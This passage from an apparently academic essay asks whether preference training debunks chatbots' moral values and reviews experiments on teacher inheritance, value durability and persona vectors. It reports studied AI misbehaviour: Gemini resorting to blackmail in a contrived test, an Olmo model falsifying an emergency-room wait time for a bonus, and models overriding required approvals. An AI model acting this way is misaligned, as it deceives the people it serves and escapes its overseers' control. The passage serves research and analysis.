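Bhatia and colleagues identify supervised fine-tuning as the stage at which a model acquires its values, but an earlier model's raters may be part of the cause. The example responses used in fine-tuning often come from models that have themselves been through preference training, as some of Olmo 3's did. The WildChat conversations that made Llama neutral came from GPT-3.5, and the Alpaca answers came from DaVinci003, both OpenAI models trained on human feedback. Raters may well have rewarded GPT-3.5 for the kind of refusals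 that appear in WildChat.

Removing preference training from a chatbot's own history doesn't remove the influence of the approval that shaped its teacher, the model that wrote its examples. Suppose your mother took a pill that makes people believe baobabs are native to Australia, and then taught you about trees. A study of your upbringing would correctly find that you learned the belief from her, but you would still hold it because of the pill, even though you never took one.

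In a follow-up, the Google DeepMind team tested how much a model inherits from its teacher. They chose three unwelcome traits that Gemini showed after fine-tuning: it expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on several sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. One set was the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

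With the same base model and prompts, blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when Gemini had written the answers but not when the answers came from Olmo's data. When the answers came from Kimi or GLM, these two traits again roughly followed the teacher's own behaviour. Distress hardly depended on the teacher but fell when the prompts changed. So the traits had no single source, and distress could have come from the prompts, from answers that only those prompts elicited, or from both.

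The team next looked for the examples responsible. About 5 percent of the prompts led one of the models to play a role. The trained model blackmailed when Gemini answered these prompts and Olmo's data supplied the other answers, but not when the two sources were swapped. Yet when the researchers deleted the role-playing prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the blackmail hardly decreased. The same happened with date confusion and the prompts that led to mentions of dates.

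Milder versions of a trait in the remaining answers might explain this. Or the answers might lead a model to imitate a whole character, as in emergent misalignment. The experiments don't decide between these explanations, and the researchers call their results preliminary. The results are evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated data written by a model with the same starting parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting parameters.

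A debunker may therefore need to do more than read the fine-tuning examples. A chatbot could have learned to excuse lies within families from answers that never mention them, because the teacher model that wrote the answers excused such lies. If raters had encouraged that leniency in the teacher, they would have influenced the chatbot too, without leaving any trace in its list of training stages or any obvious trace in its data.

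None of these studies isolated that influence. The teachers in the Gemini experiment differ in their pretraining, their examples and their reinforcement learning, so a trait that varies with the teacher could come from any of the three. A cleaner experiment would use two teachers that differ only in the preferences they learned, and Bhatia and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs. One copy of their Llama model supports abortion rights and the other opposes them, only because the labels were reversed. Each copy could write answers to ordinary questions about cooking or travel, and a fresh base model could be trained on each set. Any difference between the two new models' views on abortion would measure inherited approval.

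## Whether trained values survive conflict and further training

The remaining measure of depth is durability, or whether a value survives pressure and further training. Suppose preference training has taught the chatbot to condemn lies like the one the woman told her sister. She might ask for help keeping up the lie, which would put honesty in conflict with helpfulness. She might ask how the lie looks to someone who values family peace above honesty, and the chatbot might have learned its own verdict so thoroughly that it can't describe that person's view. Or the developer might later train the chatbot on computer code, and it might stop condemning the lie.

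Researchers have studied whether trained values hold up when norms conflict, when the context changes, and after further training. A value can hold up in one of these situations and fail in another.

### Conflict between norms

Developers commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that this training leaves a model unprepared for cases in which those norms conflict. The argument has four steps:

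1. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes require different responses to the same request.
2. Preference training strengthens a model's tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt. It doesn't give the model a capacity for normative deliberation, which would let it notice a conflict and work out which norm matters more in the case at hand.
3. Without that capacity, the wording of the prompt determines which tendency wins.
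4. A user can therefore get a model to break one norm by making a competing norm more prominent.

Millière concludes that the training is shallow, and that developers who patch each new weakness will always be a step behind.

Millière points out that preference training leaves unwanted abilities in place, and that a little further training can bring them back. Preference training also generalizes only to similar cases. A model that has learned to refuse to explain how to build a bomb will usually refuse to explain how to build a missile, but it may miss the same danger in an unfamiliar setting.

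People face such conflicts too, and Millière thinks they handle them better because they can deliberate. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who has made a promise but could prevent a serious accident by breaking it. The duty to keep the promise and the duty to prevent harm both count, but on reflection the second counts for more. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive responses from a slower process that can detect a conflict and override the first response. With practice, reflection can also change our intuitions.

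Millière admits that people often fail to deliberate, especially when they are hurried, overloaded or upset, and that con artists exploit this. He argues that people go wrong in these cases because deliberation breaks down or never starts, so the cases don't count against the value of deliberation. This is reasonable, but he bases the claim that people are far more resilient on separate studies of people and of models, not on an experiment that gave both the same conflicts.

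Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, seem to have the missing capacity. Millière is unconvinced. When he tested DeepSeek R1, its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the model went ahead with the answer anyway. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies. The method made OpenAI's o1 better at blocking harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, though o1 still failed to resist 28 percent of the attacks in one benchmark. Much stronger models have since replaced R1 and o1, so the failure rates are out of date. It is still worth asking whether a model's reasoning changes what it does.

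### When a model gains by doing wrong

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared what models judge to be right with what they do when an incentive points the other way. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes. If the reported figure is below 30, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked which figure Dana should enter, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model consistently favoured the honest one. When it played Dana in separate conversations, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

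A model might choose differently as an actor even with nothing to gain. Each scenario therefore has a twin without the incentive, and the effect of the incentive is

$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}}) - (p'_{\text{act}} - p'_{\text{judge}})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the wrong option, and the primes mark the twin. Reblitz-Richardson calculated this for 136 scenarios in which Olmo's actions were mixed or contradicted its judgement. With the incentive, the probability of the wrong option was 44 percent when acting and 26 percent when judging. Without it, the figures were 28 and 16 percent. *E* is therefore about 5 percentage points, and most of the gap between acting and judging has nothing to do with the incentive.

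In about one in five of these scenarios, Olmo usually took the action it had judged wrong. It also did so in about one in ten of the twins, and the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, so the two rates may not differ.

In a larger set of 586 scenarios, not selected for any model's behaviour, the incentive raised the probability of the wrong action by 1.8 points for Olmo 3 and 2.8 for Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. It had no detectable effect on Qwen2.5, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning switched off, or on Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute built from the same Llama base model that Meta used. An explicit order to take the wrong action raised its probability by 50 to 62 points, so the test could have detected a large effect. Meta's model and Tulu 3 share their pretraining, so the difference between them must come from post-training.

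Preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause. Olmo already showed the effect after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO did not increase it. When nothing was at stake, DPO did make both Olmo and Tulu slightly more likely to choose the advantageous option as actors than as judges, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. These are small changes in small models, and the models' judgements were often unstable. Rewording a scenario changed Olmo's preferred option 30 percent of the time.

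The study also shows that prompt format can distort comparisons between base and chat models. Because a base model has no chat format, researchers often give both versions plain text to continue. With plain text and no incentive, Olmo's chat model seemed 3.8 points more cautious as an actor than as a judge. In its own chat format, it seemed 5.5 points less cautious as an actor than as a judge. A researcher who used only plain text could have attributed caution to post-training when the format had produced it. The distortion affected Olmo and Tulu but not Meta's Llama 3.1, which offers some reassurance about Cheung and colleagues' comparison of base and chat versions in that family.

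### What reasoning changes

To test whether reasoning affects action, Reblitz-Richardson asked the models to think about what was at stake before choosing. For comparison, the models restated the situation within the same length limit without evaluating it. Thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong option by 7.7 points in Olmo and 35 points in Meta's Llama. These figures aren't comparable, because Olmo rarely finished its reasoning within the limit. In Olmo, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

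This is the best available reply to Millière because the reasoning moved the models' actions towards their own earlier judgements. But in nearly all of these scenarios the rule-following option was also the less harmful one, so the result doesn't show whether the models were weighing harms or just recalling a rule.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore had other language models write more scenarios, and kept 264 in which waiting for a required approval would let an absent person suffer a loss. The model could wait, openly break the rule to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would not prevent it in time. In the scenarios where its choice was clear, GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule 54 percent of the time without reasoning and 25 percent with it. Reasoning also moved Olmo towards following the rule. It moved Llama towards contacting the approver, but the effect was only about a seventh as large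 as before, which might mean that the person's loss had some influence on Llama's choices.

Ross would probably not count most of this as deliberation, since the model seems to follow the stated rule even when breaking it would prevent harm. But a developer could reasonably want that, because an AI system that overrides approval procedures whenever its own reasoning favours doing so would be hard to supervise. The experiment suggests that reasoning can make a trained norm more durable, but it gives little evidence that reasoning helps a model judge when to make an exception to the norm.

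### Whether other perspectives can still be drawn out

A chatbot that condemns the woman's lie by default may still be able to explain, when asked, why someone else would excuse it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training towards one perspective destroys this ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each end.

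The researchers measured a model's default, the answer it gives when nobody specifies a perspective, and its steerability, whether its answer fits a perspective it is told to adopt. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the defaults of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 almost completely, well before the models had gone through the training data once. The shift extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

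The models were highly steerable before this training and became steadily less so. By the end, they often chose the trained answer even when told to take the opposing view. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further. The models also lost steerability when they wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two, though this happened later.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still tell which answer fitted the opposing view. On questions where steering failed, the models usually no longer could. Only a small share of the failures looked like a refusal to follow instructions.

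Brief further training repaired the loss. The researchers trained Llama models whose steerability and recognition had fallen almost to zero to match answers to perspectives. Both measures rose above 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Some of the recovery may reflect the similar wording of the two tasks. But such brief training could hardly have taught the models collectivism from scratch, so the earlier training had probably blocked access to that perspective without erasing it.

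Ordinary preference training mixes many aims and is much less one-sided than this, so deployed chatbots may lose less. Still, the result bears on Street's worry about contaminated tools. If the chatbot can state the case for excusing the woman's lie, it can check its verdict against that case, but asking it to reconsider will accomplish little if it can't even recognize the case.

### Training the same model on different opinions

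In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how far later training can undo an opinion that earlier training produced. They used three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they took survey questions on which the two groups' most common answers differ. They reworded half the questions into 25 versions each for training and held out the other half. They made eleven training sets for each pair, raising the share of one group's answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

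They trained base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning, because the base models had picked the first option on nearly every question. Some paths then added DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

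If *p* is the first group's share of the training answers, and the trained model agrees with that group on *n*₁ questions and with the other on *n*₂, its agreement score is

$$A(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Training amplifies an imbalance if *A*(*p*) is on the same side of one half as *p* but further from it. The table gives the average amplification on questions that training covered, across the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column covers another experiment, on removing a political preference.

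| Training path | Average amplification, in points | Starting models, out of 11, that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | none (after a second round of SFT) |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | at most 2 in each family |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | at most 2 in each family |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | Llama 4, Qwen 5, OLMo 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | Llama 3, Qwen 7, OLMo 0 |

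Part of the amplification comes from the measure, which counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60 percent probability on every question would score 100 percent. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank for every path but did not disappear, and it shrank most for supervised fine-tuning. Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out reasoning before answering, although their opinions still followed the mixture.

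The models' opinions shifted in the same direction on questions that training had not covered, but by less, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers.

The GRPO results don't match the theory of the KL optimum. This training had no KL penalty, so at the optimum the model would have given the majority answer every time. Yet the paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. The researchers suggest that when most of a model's sampled answers agree, their rewards hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little training signal.

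### What a second round of training removes

To test whether trained values could be removed, Liu and colleagues started with eleven fine-tuned versions of each base model. The Llama versions ranged from wholly Republican answers to almost wholly Democratic ones. The researchers then varied the mix of Republican and Democratic examples in the last stage of training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a nearly even mix could balance every version's answers, however extreme that version had been at the start.

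DPO left much more of the earlier preference in place. A balanced set of comparisons hardly changed a model's leaning. A Llama model that had learned only Republican answers became roughly neutral when 70 percent of the comparisons favoured Democratic ones. GRPO failed completely on that model. It still leaned Republican after training that rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because the model produced too few of them for GRPO to reinforce.

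These results do not establish that opinions generally withstand preference training. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so it may have removed more because it took larger steps. In the three-stage paths, the middle stage used the same mixture as the first and so reinforced the preference that the last stage had to remove. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO runs, which used a larger learning rate than Liu's, readily pushed a mostly neutral model to either side of the abortion debate. These experiments also do not measure how durable values from pretraining are, because the base models' answers were too uninformative to reveal any.

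### How a model's history affects its stability

Two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily someone could change those answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 versions of Llama with different training histories. They tried to move each version towards the party it agreed with less and recorded how many of its answers switched. The table shows some results for versions with two stages of training.

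| Leaning after first stage → after last stage | Told to give the other answer | Half of the last stage's changes removed | Trained on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican → Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral → Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Neutral → Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic → Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |
| Republican → Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |

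Models that had a clear leaning after the first stage mostly resisted instructions to switch, even if the last stage had reversed that leaning. Models that began neutral were easier to persuade, perhaps because balanced training leaves a model unsure of its answers. But reversed opinions were less stable when the researchers changed the model's weights. This is partly to be expected when the change removed half of the training that had caused the reversal. The test with 40 opposing examples is more independent, and after three stages of training it showed a larger contrast. The examples switched 62 to 83 percent of answers in models with reversed opinions, compared with 25 to 28 percent in models whose leaning had never changed.

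Someone who only talked to a model could therefore mistake a reversed opinion for a deeply held one. If preference training had turned a lenient chatbot into one that condemns the woman's lie, the chatbot might keep condemning it when she argued, then become lenient again after a little unrelated training. No one has tested this with moral verdicts, which may behave differently from survey opinions.

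A model's opinions can also pass to other models trained on its answers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' did. The difference was smallest, but still present, when the teachers had received the same balanced fine-tuning and differed only in their DPO labels.

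This is close to the missing experiment on inherited approval, and it strengthens the debunker's case that raters can influence a chatbot they never trained. It also complicates the findings about Gemini, because some of the smaller models came from different families than their teachers. A model can therefore pick up its teacher's opinions from unrelated answers even when the two don't share a starting point.

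### Losing a value as a side effect

Later training can also weaken a value that nobody is trying to change. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 model given extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples, then tested both on questions where animals' interests were at stake.

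On the English questions, the compassion-trained model scored 60.2 percent before fine-tuning. The copy fine-tuned for helpfulness fell to 35.7 percent, while the copy fine-tuned on coding scored 65.2 percent, a change that could be due to chance. When a rancher asked how to manage wild horses, the helpfulness copy explained only the logistics of culling. The coding copy also listed culling as an option, but it discussed the ethical problems and suggested fertility control. The gap between the copies persisted in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

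Reinforcement learning did more damage. After GRPO, the model scored 15.4 percent when trained for helpfulness and 30.3 percent when trained for coding, so coding training preserved compassion only in the gentler setting. Both runs included a KL penalty (β = 0.1), but it evidently did little to preserve the model's answers about animals.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve opinions and judgements, whereas coding draws on different parts of the model. That is plausible, but the helpfulness data was also poor. The helpfulness copy's score on control questions fell from 56 to 22 percent, so it may have become worse at answering questions in general. The two reinforcement-learning runs also used different reward models. On a broader test of moral reasoning in English, the coding copy led by 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in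 another, so only the result about animals looks dependable.

A debunker would find this kind of erosion harder to trace than a deliberate change, because raters could weaken a disposition without ever judging an answer on the topic it concerns.

### Evolved tendencies under upbringing and reflection

Levy and Levy's examples of rapid moral change show that human moral judgements are not especially durable either. Street accepts that people can resist an evolved tendency, but resisting it doesn't remove it. In the psychological account Millière uses, deliberation overrides an intuitive response, but the response may return the next time, particularly when the person is tired or under pressure. He also mentions moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it.

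Something similar may happen in models. Liu and colleagues could often bring back an earlier political leaning by weakening the training that had reversed it, and Dierking and colleagues recovered perspectives that seemed to be lost. In both cases, later training had suppressed an earlier disposition without destroying it. The resemblance is loose, because the researchers had to change the models' weights, whereas a person can fall back on an old intuition just when hurried.

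The greater difference is in what the next generation inherits. Upbringing can teach a child to overcome a tendency to favour relatives, but it doesn't rewrite the genes behind that tendency, so the child's children must learn to overcome it too. Further training of a language model changes the same parameters that hold its earlier values, so any model a developer builds from that version starts with those changes.

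## Whether a brief influence can debunk

If preference training mostly leaves a model's moral dispositions alone, a debunker who blames the raters seems to be blaming the wrong people. Spelled out, this argument from brevity has two premises and a conclusion:

- *Explanation premise.* A process debunks a moral belief only if it explains why someone holds that belief rather than a different one.
- *Brevity premise.* Brief, penalized preference training leaves most of a model's moral dispositions as it found them.
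- *Conclusion.* Preference training therefore debunks few of those dispositions.

In the case of the woman who lied to her sister about being broke, the argument would be that the chatbot tended to condemn such lies before raters compared its answers, so the raters' approval isn't why it condemned hers.

Philosophers have defended the explanation premise. Shafer-Landau's reconstruction of the debunkers' case includes a version of it, requiring that selection pushed people towards some moral beliefs rather than others. McKay shows why an influence doesn't debunk a belief merely by helping to produce it. He believes he is sitting at a red table partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever colour the table was. His belief is still justified because the table's colour also guides it.

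The brevity premise has narrower support. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on standard data mainly reinforces the values a model already expresses, but they study only post-training and leave the effect of pretraining to later work. Both the step from their finding to a claim about debunking and the argument as a whole are reconstructions.

### A counterfactual in place of a cause

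According to Shafer-Landau, Justin Clarke-Doane thinks in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that debunkers can do without the explanation premise, so they don't have to show that natural selection actually influenced anyone's morals. They need to show only that our moral beliefs would have been the same even if the basic moral truths had been very different.

A debunker could make the same argument about the chatbot. If lying to a sister about money had been morally fine, the same training would still have produced a chatbot that condemned it, unless that moral difference had changed what people wrote or what raters preferred. The argument considers all the causes of the chatbot's judgment together, so it doesn't depend on how long preference training lasted or how much it changed.

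Shafer-Landau answers that we would need a reason to accept the counterfactual, and that the best reason would be evidence that selection pushes people towards particular moral beliefs. He also wonders whether we can imagine the basic moral truths being very different, since a code that praised cruelty and betrayal for their own sake might not count as a morality. His case doesn't depend on this second reply, which works better for cruelty than for the woman's lie because most people can easily imagine that a white lie about money is harmless.

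His point about evidence also applies to chatbots. We have good grounds for the counterfactual in their case, because we know how developers train them and no stage of training scores answers by their moral truth. But these grounds are facts about causes, and they apply to all of training. A debunker who relies on them is arguing against everything the chatbot learned about morality, not just what it learned from the raters.

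Clarke-Doane is not a debunker, and in later work he questions whether the counterfactual would undermine anything. He points out in *Debunking Arguments* that if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed that they did, yet nobody gives up believing in chairs for that reason.

Clarke-Doane then considers whether a belief's history might undermine it by showing that it is not safe. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held a false belief instead. If evolution made our basic moral beliefs inevitable, we could not easily have had different ones. Philosophers widely suppose that basic moral truths could not have been different either. On these assumptions, if our basic moral beliefs are true, they are also safe. Clarke-Doane notes the irony that a debunker's own account of the origin of moral beliefs can make them look more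 secure. He suggests that information about a belief's origin may undermine it only by giving us reason to doubt that it is safe or that it would have changed if the truth had been different, but he leaves open whether this principle is correct.

If safety matters, meaning that a belief could not easily have been false, the shortness of preference training could count against a chatbot's values. When a training run takes less than a day, a company can repeat it the following week with different comparisons. If two such runs would produce opposite verdicts on the same question, at least one verdict is false, and the model could have ended up with either.

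However, the low cost of reversing a verdict doesn't by itself settle how easily the verdict could have been different. Hardly any developer would pay raters to reward lying to a sister, so a chatbot's verdict on the woman's lie may be quite secure even if it would cost very little to reverse. On a question that divides the public, such as abortion, a different contractor or a new page of instructions for raters might be enough to produce the opposite answer.

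### Fast causes and partial causes

The baobab pill already shows that a cause can act instantly and still debunk the belief it produces. Shafer-Landau gives another example, in which a man claims that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish because he has assumed that the number equals the American trade deficit for 2011. He formed the belief in a moment, and we can dismiss it without knowing how many fish there are.

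A reliable influence on belief can be as brief as an unreliable one. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* discusses Street's contrast between learning a fact about President Hayes from a schoolteacher and having a hypnotist implant it. Either might take a minute, but we trust the teacher because competent teachers try to pass on true beliefs about history, whereas a hypnotist could as easily have implanted a false one.

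The shortness of preference training can therefore protect a chatbot's values from debunking only if it indicates that the influence was small. Shafer-Landau observes that a belief pill fully causes a belief, while evolution may only incline people in certain directions. He admits that a pill that worked 70 percent of the time would still be worrying. But the size of a distorting influence matters because an incomplete one leaves room for other processes to correct it, as they did for abolitionists who grew up in the slave-owning South.

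One rough way to measure how much preference training contributed to a verdict is to ask what share of the chatbot's condemnations would not have occurred without it. If *p*₀ is the chance of condemnation before preference training and *p*₁ is the chance afterwards, and training never turned a condemnation into an excuse, that share is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If an influence raises the rate of condemnation from 90 to 95 percent, it accounts for about 5 percent of condemnations, because 18 of every 19 would have occurred anyway. If it raises the rate from 1 to 99.6 percent, it accounts for 99 percent of them. This fits Kahane's suggestion that we should lower our confidence in proportion to the influence. In the first case, the woman would have little reason to lower hers.

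But the measure compares the chatbot with a version that had no preference training. The explanation premise is about why the chatbot gives one verdict rather than another, so we also need to know what verdicts it would have given if different raters had supplied the preferences.

### Twin models

Developers could train one copy of a pretrained model on comparisons that favour condemning lies like the woman's, and a second copy on the same comparisons with every label reversed. If the copies then disagree, the labels explain their verdicts. Developers could also use identical labels to train two models that had different pretraining. If those models disagree, pretraining explains at least part of the difference.

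At its optimum, training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a verdict by a fixed factor, which gives an idea of what to expect. The table uses invented starting points and shows a weak push, which multiplies or divides the odds of condemnation by 2.1 (a log-odds shift of 0.75), and a strong push, which does so by 148 (a shift of 5).

| Chance of condemnation before | Weak push to condemn | Weak push to excuse | Strong push to condemn | Strong push to excuse |
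|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 81% | 99.9% | 6% |
| 20% | 35% | 11% | 97% | 0.2% |

Each row shows how opposite labels affect copies of one model, and each column shows how the same labels affect models with different pretraining. A model's usual verdict depends on its pretraining when preference training is weak, whichever verdict the raters favor, and on the labels when preference training is strong.

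The top row also shows a flaw in the argument from brevity. A strong push to condemn the lie raises the model's rate of condemning it from 90 percent to 99.9 percent, and a developer who compared its answers before and after would report that preference training had hardly changed them. Yet an equally strong push in the other direction would have lowered the rate to 6 percent. The brevity premise would be true of this model, because training left its disposition much as it was. But the raters' choice would still explain why the model condemns the lie rather than excusing it, because they could have reversed the verdict and didn't. So a small change is weak evidence of a small influence, especially when the raters agree with what the model already tended to say.

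Real models seem to fall between the table's extremes. In Bhatia and colleagues' work on immigration, copies trained with PPO hardly differed. Copies trained with DPO moved apart, but they report that the copy rewarded for opposing immigration shifted only partway and did not make opposition its main stance. Reward models trained on the same labels but with different pretraining kept different values. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounts for over a quarter of the variation in how differently ten leading reward models rank words. They also cite work by Murthy and colleagues on how language models trade off values, where the gaps between base models were also widest at the start of preference training and narrowed without closing.

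Even a clear result from the twins would establish only the causal premise of a debunking argument. Two pupils with opposing history teachers will disagree, but their disagreement doesn't discredit the pupil whose teacher was competent. The debunker must still argue that the raters' choices had no suitable connection to moral truth.

### Choosing among characters

A defender of the brevity premise could reply that even strong preference training adds nothing new to the model. On this view, the model could already produce both verdicts, and the raters only chose which one it would give people.

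Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains, but they consider it useful for predicting that behaviour.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters in saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They studied evil, flattery, rudeness and humour. At each stage of pretraining, they had the model write as characters with and without each trait, and used the average difference in activations between the two as a direction for strengthening the trait, much as Yu and colleagues did with moral foundations. In one example, someone finds a neighbour's wallet full of cash,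 and the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet.

Usable directions appeared after about 0.22 percent of pretraining, and directions from base models still worked on the finished chat model. The researchers conclude: "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." The early directions were rough, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means identical. The experiment shows that a chat model can still express evil when researchers push it that way, but not that it tends to.

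How easily these traits could be brought out also changed a good deal. After supervised fine-tuning, only rudeness had become harder to bring out, while evil and flattery became harder after direct preference optimization (DPO). So even if every character comes from pretraining, preference training helps determine which ones a user is likely to see.

A choir director who auditions a hundred singers and accepts twenty doesn't change anyone's voice. Her choice explains why the audience hears people who can hold a tune, but it doesn't explain why any of the twenty can do so.

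The woman who asks about her lie is in the position of the audience. If training raises the chance of condemnation from 1 to 99 percent, it has changed the chatbot's moral disposition, even if the chatbot could have given either verdict before training. The brevity premise is plausible if it is about the range of moral views a model can express. But the debunker is challenging the view the chatbot does express, which the raters may have influenced much more.

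### Moving the challenge to pretraining

If the argument from brevity did succeed, and raters had contributed almost nothing to the chatbot's morals, those morals would come mostly from text that people wrote. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that models that learn to imitate people's arguments also learn those people's implicit values. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), an AI system can absorb evolved human morality from regularities in human data, or developers can instil it through RLHF and written constitutions. In both cases, the morality comes from people whose moral psychology natural selection may have distorted.

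Clearing the raters of blame would therefore move the debunker's challenge to an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. If natural selection gave people a groundless conviction that they owe more to relatives than to strangers, advice columns are full of that conviction, and a model has to learn it to predict them. The chatbot might then tell the woman that lying to a sister is worse than lying to a bank, and the length of preference training would not make that judgement more trustworthy.

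Dale and Saad point out that many debunking arguments target one group of values rather than all of them. The philosopher François Jaquet, for example, argues that the values that come from speciesism, our tendency to favour our own species, are unjustified. If he is right, a chatbot that learned from human writing to put people's interests ahead of animals' has inherited an unjustified value. Developers who aim to match human preferences would have no reason to remove it, since raters probably share it.

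*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is more optimistic about the same inheritance. It holds that language models don't separate knowledge from values, so their answers must typically be good as well as correct. But "good" here means conforming to human values, and the debunker doubts those values. Base models also learn to imitate cruel and dishonest speakers.

Moving the challenge from the raters to human writing makes the debunker's case harder to support. An argument against the raters could draw on training records and experiments with twins, but an argument against human writing needs the disputed claim that natural selection pervasively shaped human morality. If Levy and Levy are right that culture mostly shaped it, this argument gives no more reason to doubt the chatbot's inherited values than to doubt ours. Human writing also includes people's attempts to correct their own moral mistakes,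 such as abolitionist pamphlets. If such efforts brought anyone closer to the truth, a model could have learned from the results.

Inheritance from text creates a problem that people don't have to the same degree. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. On the view it describes, post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and the assistant's values depend on what those fragments contain. The paper warns that the result may be a patchwork with values nobody intended. For example, a chatbot might get its view of sisters from a family counsellor and its view of debts from a collection agency. A person with both views would probably notice the conflict when a sister asked for a loan, but next-token prediction doesn't require a model to reconcile them.

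### Benchmarks from before preference training

Shafer-Landau's Natural Reply offers a possible defence against debunking: use the moral beliefs that a suspect influence did not shape to check the rest. It is very hard to tell which beliefs those are in humans, but a model's developers can compare its answers with those of the copy they saved before preference training.

A base model may not answer questions at all, so researchers need a way to elicit its judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) did this without human supervision, using an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. They tested it with four models on three collections of moral and social judgements. On two of the collections, Norm Bank and ETHICS, it did better than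 every base model and chatbot they compared it with. Models fine-tuned on its labels did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

Judgements like these could expose distortions that later training introduced. Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in the chat version of Llama 3.1 and none in its base model. If that chatbot advised the woman to say nothing more to her sister, she would have reason to suspect that post-training had biased the advice.

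The contaminated-tools argument limits when pretraining can serve as a check on preference training. Vavova notes that we can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside all our senses at once, we have nothing left to test them with. Similarly, we can check preference training against pretraining if we doubt only the raters, but if we doubt human moral psychology, the base model needs checking too.

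Alizadeh and colleagues' method shows the difficulty especially clearly. Street thinks reflection can achieve coherence even when all its starting points are wrong, so a coherent set of labels could still be mistaken. And a test that scores moral judgements against human answers will count a mistake as correct if nearly everyone makes it. High scores are good evidence that a base model has absorbed common moral opinion, but they can't establish that this opinion is right.

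The benchmarks may also carry some of the raters' influence. Recent pretraining text probably includes many answers from preference-trained chatbots, and developers now add assistant-style examples before post-training begins. A base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would be a cleaner benchmark, but its judgements could still be unreliable, because a model without the raters' influence may still know little about morality.

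### Credit and blame

A belief's history can also support it. Street considers such a history for human values, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths because this ability helped them survive. She rejects it as a poor scientific explanation. A developer might more plausibly tell a similar story about a chatbot, in which the company chose thoughtful raters, the raters preferred sound moral advice, and so the chatbot gives it.

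This story needs the raters to have made a difference, just as the debunker's story does. The figures for the twins provide a way to compare the two. For any verdict, let

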